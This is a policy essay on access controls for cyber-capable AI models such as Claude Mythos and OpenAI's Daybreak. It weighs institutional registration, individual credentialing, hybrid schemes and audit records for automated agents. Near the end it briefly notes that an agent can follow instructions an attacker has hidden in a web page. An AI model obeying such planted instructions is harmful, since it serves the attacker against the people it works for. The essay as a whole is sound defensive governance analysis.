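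Suppose a volunteer maintains a free file-compression program that thousands of companies have built into their products, and someone reports a bug that crashes it. With Anthropic's Defense Access, the volunteer should be able to confirm that the bug is real. If she wants to develop a full exploit to learn whether an attacker could take over a computer, she needs Red Team Access, which she can't apply for on her own.

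A sponsor could solve this problem. A foundation that supports open-source software could register as an institution and give seats to volunteers, much as a hospital lets residents prescribe under its registration number. A bug bounty platform, which passes researchers' reports to software makers and handles the rewards, could do the same. The sponsor would know the volunteer's past work and could ask why she wanted an exploit.

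However, a sponsor would have to vouch for people it rarely meets, and a foundation with a small budget might not want to risk paying for their mistakes. Anthropic also requires Red Team customers to use devices that their organisation controls, and foundations don't usually own their volunteers' laptops. A developer that wanted sponsors would probably have to cap their liability and let them provide volunteers with secure remote computers.

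### What a personal credential adds

Individual credentialing lets a researcher qualify through her own identity and record, without needing an employer or a sponsor. This matters for security because bug bounty hunters, academics, hobbyists and staff at small businesses account for a significant share of the flaws reported worldwide, according to experts quoted in The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*. Individual credentialing also lets the developer see whose account made a request.

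A badly chosen credential can shut out almost everyone. In May 2026 the British government was planning to reform the Computer Misuse Act, the country's main hacking law, by giving some researchers a defence in court. Sources briefed on the plan told The Record that only British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify. About 300 people had that accreditation, in a sector that employs nearly 70,000.

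The plan was also limited to scanning internet-connected systems, and a researcher would have to stop as soon as she identified a flaw. She couldn't confirm that the flaw was real, although owners often want proof before they fix anything.

Critics called the accreditation "pay to play". Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the British government, said that tying protection to jobs or certificates would favour big companies and "criminalise the individual, not the act". The government reportedly worried that a broad legal defence would also protect criminals. That worry is reasonable, but it isn't a reason to require the same certificate from a bug hunter with twenty years of good reports as from somebody with none.

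The plan may exclude fewer people in the long run than the figure of 300 suggests, because more would seek accreditation if the law rewarded it. The plan also concerns prosecution, not access to AI models. Still, a developer could easily make the same mistake by demanding a qualification that few good researchers have needed. The developer would do better to accept evidence researchers already have, such as public credit for flaws they have reported.

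Portugal instead judges researchers by what they do. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) describes a 2025 Portuguese law that protects good-faith security work if researchers meet certain conditions. They may act only to find flaws, must report them immediately, and must not install malware or knock a service offline. They have ten days after the owner fixes the problem to delete any data they obtained.

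A court can apply these conditions because it looks at what someone has already done. A developer has to decide whether to give a user access to a model before the user does anything, so it can't rely on the conditions alone. But it could check the user's identity first, include similar conditions in the agreement and withdraw access if the user broke them. It then wouldn't have to guess from a certificate whether the user would behave well.

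### Does the user have permission?

Even a well-chosen credential can't show that a particular test is lawful. Suppose a freelance tester with an excellent record asks a model to break into a clinic's booking website. The clinic may have hired her, or she may be angry about a bill, and her credential would look the same either way.

The developer could ask her to prove that the clinic agreed. For example, the clinic could put a code from the developer on its website, as businesses already do to show other online services that they control a web address. This would work for websites but not for a printer inside the clinic's network. It could also fail if she had already broken in and could post the code herself.

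Much security research doesn't involve anyone else's computer. A researcher who downloads a browser and looks for flaws in it on her own laptop usually doesn't need anyone's permission. Individual credentialing therefore works better for research on downloaded software than for tests of live systems, which require the owner's permission. The research isn't necessarily less dangerous, though, because an exploit that works on her copy may work on millions of others.

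For work on live systems, a testing firm has an advantage over an individual user because it normally signs a contract with the client before the test, and someone other than the tester can check it. That check matters more than the firm's size. A three-person firm that always checks the contract may be safer than a bank where nobody does.

### What have researchers proposed?

Ee and Kraprayoon were among the researchers who coined the term "differential access" in a May 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. The term means shaping who can use powerful cyber tools so that defenders gain more than attackers. A developer can promote low-risk functions widely, manage access to riskier ones and deny the most dangerous to all but a few.

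The report proposed that AI developers form small, trusted coalitions with companies and foundations whose software reaches huge numbers of people. Its examples included Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which later became partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. If these organisations could quickly find and fix flaws in their own code, before attackers had similar tools, everyone who used the code would benefit.

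In 2026 Ee and Kraprayoon argued that restricting access is only a start, and that it gives defenders time to prepare but also divides people into haves and have-nots. They want governments and companies to decide which defenders need help first, turn the models into tools those defenders can use, and send engineers to help install them. A login alone does not make a hospital safer if nobody there is free to use it.

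Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the US government to have a larger role. Developers don't see classified threat intelligence, so they may not know which water company or power station most needs help. The government could identify these organisations and negotiate access for them. Even after a developer approves a small utility, the utility might not be able to afford much use, because Claude Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models.

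These proposals choose organisations largely by how much damage an attack on them would do, but a developer worried about misuse would choose them by how well they supervise their staff. These criteria can conflict. A rural water company, for example, may be vital to its town but have nobody to supervise its only IT manager. In that case, it is probably best for a well-supervised security firm to use the model on the company's behalf.

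### Should there be a gate at all?

Some critics object to the restrictions themselves. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that the current approach is excessive and concentrates power in a few companies. The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, says another strategy would be more effective than tiered access, because security still depends on defenders finding and fixing flaws before attackers exploit them.

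In June 2026 a group led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, asked the US government to lift an order restricting two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that the signatories, who included the heads of several security companies, argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. According to SC Media, they called the models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and said that other models, including an open Chinese one, had similar abilities.

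The letter is a good argument against keeping a function from defenders when attackers can get it elsewhere, but a weaker one against checking who uses a model that is better than the alternatives. The signatories were also objecting to a government order, which is different from a scheme that lets defenders apply and get an answer within days.

No scheme for approving users is likely to work for long, since open-weight models keep improving. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that controlled access may slow the spread of offensive abilities but is unlikely to last. Ee and Kraprayoon put the lag between the best models and open-weight ones at about eight months, based on past trends. A two-week review uses about 6% of that time, while a year-long review would finish after open-weight models had caught up. Designs should therefore be judged partly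 on speed, and developers should stop requiring approval for capabilities that anyone can get by downloading an open-weight model.

A developer also has to decide where the tiers begin and who can challenge its decisions. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, raises the questions of who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what people can do if they are excluded. It contrasts the European Union's AI Office, whose powers to examine models are set out in published law, with a US executive order that relies on a classified threshold. A freelancer who can't find out why a developer refused her access is in a similar position to a company that can't see the government's threshold.

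### How would a hybrid work?

A hybrid of the two designs would combine a registered organisation, individually verified users and a named official. In the example of the bank with forty analysts, the developer would check the bank once. Each analyst would then have her identity verified and sign in with a security key that only she held. The official would decide who got access and confirm that each test had the system owner's permission.

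Each part makes up for a weakness in another. The bank's registration doesn't show which analyst made a request, but her login does. The official's approval should show that she had permission for the test, which her login alone doesn't. If the official approves tests carelessly, the developer still has the bank's promise to pay for any damage.

But if the developer and the bank both check the same analyst, each might skip looking into her past because it assumes the other has done so. Their agreement should therefore state who checks what. For example, the developer could verify her identity, and the bank could judge her skill, her conduct and her need for a seat.

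OpenAI doesn't yet combine the two designs in this way. Individual Daybreak users must turn on Advanced Account Security, but according to OpenAI's help pages, it isn't available for enterprise-managed accounts. An analyst therefore can't add the individual credential to her work account. Her employer can require its own strong sign-in, but OpenAI has no matching personal check to link to it.

### How many checks would each design need?

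Suppose 500 firms want access for 40 users each, or 20,000 people in total. Suppose also that checking an organisation takes ten hours and confirming a person's identity takes fifteen minutes. These figures are all illustrative.

| Design | Checks on organisations | Checks on people | Total checks | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional registration | 500 | 0 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Individual credentialing | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
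| Hybrid | 500 | 20,000 | 20,500 | 10,000 |

On these assumptions, the two pure designs take the same amount of work, although one involves forty times as many checks. The hybrid takes 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for six full-time staff at 1,700 hours each. A company that spends billions of dollars on computers could easily afford that.

If the developer also had to judge each person's skill, and this made a personal check take two hours, individual credentialing would need 40,000 hours, or about 24 staff. The hybrid would still need only 10,000 hours because employers would take on the work of judging their own analysts' skill, which they already do when hiring. So the hybrid could take much less of the developer's time than individual credentialing, even though it involves 500 more checks.

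The British government counts nearly 70,000 security workers, about three and a half times the number of users in the example. Confirming all their identities once would take 17,500 hours, or about a year's work for ten staff. Even a developer with customers in many countries could probably manage the identity checks. But the UK's accreditation has only 300 holders, too few to give each of the example's 500 firms one qualified person.

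If the identity check wrongly failed 1% of honest users, it would also shut out 200 of the 20,000. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn an individual's failed check, so a user with an unusual passport may be stuck. Under a hybrid, her employer could check her documents in person and vouch for her.

The developer could reduce its work by letting firms verify users' identities, as hospitals are allowed to do for electronic prescribing, and then rechecking a sample. If it rechecked 5% of users, it would check 1,000 individuals and 500 organisations. A dishonest firm might get a false identity past a sample that small, so this approach would be reasonable for defensive work but risky for tests of power grids.

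The example leaves out everyone who doesn't work for one of the 500 firms. If 2,000 independent researchers also applied, a developer using institutional registration would reject them all without checking any of them. Adding a separate route for them to the hybrid would require 2,000 personal checks, or 500 hours if the developer only confirmed who they were. That is little extra work for keeping them in the scheme.

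### Where do the older regimes fit badly?

The select agent program relies heavily on inspecting particular rooms. A bank's analyst can use a hosted model from her kitchen, so a developer would learn little by inspecting the bank's offices. Checking which computers could reach the model would be more useful.

The program is also too slow to copy closely, because its reviews can take years. OpenAI released one specialised cyber model in August 2026 and a better one in November. If customers had needed a long new review for each model, many would still have been waiting for access to the first when the second came out.

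The DEA's system fits cyber access badly because an exploit, unlike a prescribed drug, can be reused. A doctor prescribes a fixed amount of a drug for one patient, and the tablets are gone once the patient has taken them. But someone who gets an exploit for a single approved test can copy it and use it against every computer with the same flaw, so counting requests to a model is much less useful than counting tablets.

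The arms-export rules (ITAR) depend partly on nationality, a test that proved hard to apply to AI models in June 2026. According to RUSI, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Commerce Department doesn't run the ITAR, but its order similarly distinguished Americans from foreigners. Anthropic suspended the models for every customer to avoid the difficulty of restricting access by nationality.

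A developer that registers a bank may know the bank's address and registration number but not the citizenship of its forty analysts. *Policy Pulse* reports that the Commerce Department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

All three regimes are also designed around a person carrying out each important act. A scientist opens the freezer, a doctor signs the prescription and an official signs the export application. An AI agent may carry out such acts without a person at the keyboard.

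### Who made the request when a program sent it?

Security teams increasingly want software to run on its own. Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7 told Computer Weekly that defenders need to run automated scans and agent-led attack tests "at machine speed". The British plan would do little for such teams because it would require an accredited researcher to carry out tests personally. The Record found that the government hadn't addressed whether work by an AI agent would count.

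Suppose a bank runs a nightly program that uses a cyber-capable model to look for flaws in its payroll software. One analyst wrote the program, a second changed its instructions last month, and a manager approved the original plan. At 3 a.m., the program sends the model a request that looks like an attack on another company. None of the three wrote that request, and they may not have been monitoring the program at the time.

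The developer's log might not name individual analysts. When a customer's software connects directly to OpenAI's models, access is tied to the project and its API key rather than to a person. OpenAI also lets customers turn on Daybreak for "headless" requests, which a program sends without a person operating it. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts requests only from approved internet addresses. That makes a stolen key harder to use from elsewhere, but doesn't show which analyst was responsible for a request.

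Anthropic recommends replacing API keys, which anyone can copy, with Workload Identity Federation. This method gives each workload (a running program, such as the nightly scanner) its own temporary credential.

Usually, the bank first tells the developer which computer system it trusts to identify its programs. When the scanner starts, that system gives it a signed statement identifying it. The scanner sends the statement to the developer, which checks the signature and the bank's rules and returns a pass that soon expires, often within an hour. The scanner uses the pass for its requests and gets a new one when needed.

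A short-lived pass removes the permanent key that a departing analyst could take home. A thief who copied the pass would have only a short time to use it, but a thief who controlled the scanner could keep getting new ones. The pass identifies only the scanner, so the bank and the developer need a fuller record to find out who was responsible for it.

| What the record should contain | Entry for the nightly scanner |
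|---|---|
| The person responsible | The analyst who currently owns the job, under her own user ID |
| The approver | The manager who allowed the job to run |
| The program | Its name, its instructions and who last changed them |
| The target and the permission | The payroll software, with the owner's approval and its end date |
| Other agents | Each agent that the scanner started, and the limits on it |
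| The actions | Each request and command, with the time and the result |

The first line matters most. Every automated job should have one current human owner. If she loses her seat, the job should stop until someone else takes it over. Without this rule, the scanner could run for years after everyone who understood it had left. The developer doesn't need to hold the whole record, but the bank should be able to produce it within hours.

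Naming an analyst as a job's owner shows who must answer questions about it, but doesn't prove that she caused any harm. An agent can follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. The record should therefore include what the agent read before it acted, so that investigators can tell whether its instructions came from the analyst or an attacker.

An independent researcher can keep the same kind of record, and it may be simpler because she fills most of the roles. But she would be both the owner and the approver. That is probably acceptable when she works on software running on her own computer. A second person should confirm that she has permission before the agent starts testing somebody else's live system.

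### Matching the design to the risk

The right design depends on what someone could do with the access if every check failed. In Anthropic's own tests, Defense Access unlocked few successful attacks, so admitting a bad user would do fairly little harm, and the loss from excluding good users is comparatively large. Red Team Access unlocked most of the model's attacking ability, which justifies more checks and longer delays.

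For the highest-risk work, it may be better to give customers no direct access. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt propose that US agencies test federal networks with autonomous tools, and suggest that this could later help the government assess critical infrastructure outside government. A power company could then learn about flaws in its systems without anyone there having access to the model. But it would have to let a government team and its AI agents into those systems, and some companies would rather do the work themselves.

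| Access | Best design | Reason | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, such as analysing malware or confirming a flaw | Individual credentialing for independent researchers; institutional registration for firms, which choose their own users | The function adds little attacking ability, and strict checks would shut out many useful people | A patient attacker with a clean record could still get some help |
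| High risk, such as exploit development and penetration tests | The hybrid, with sponsors for independent researchers | It links each request to a person and requires somebody else to confirm permission | Foundations and bug bounty platforms may not agree to act as sponsors |
| Highest risk, such as attack tests on power grids | The hybrid, with very few users, government help with checks and approval of every test; otherwise a specialist team that runs the tests for the customer | One misused seat could cause enormous damage, so slow and expensive checks are worthwhile | Secret criteria could exclude good defenders, and a trusted insider could still pass every check |
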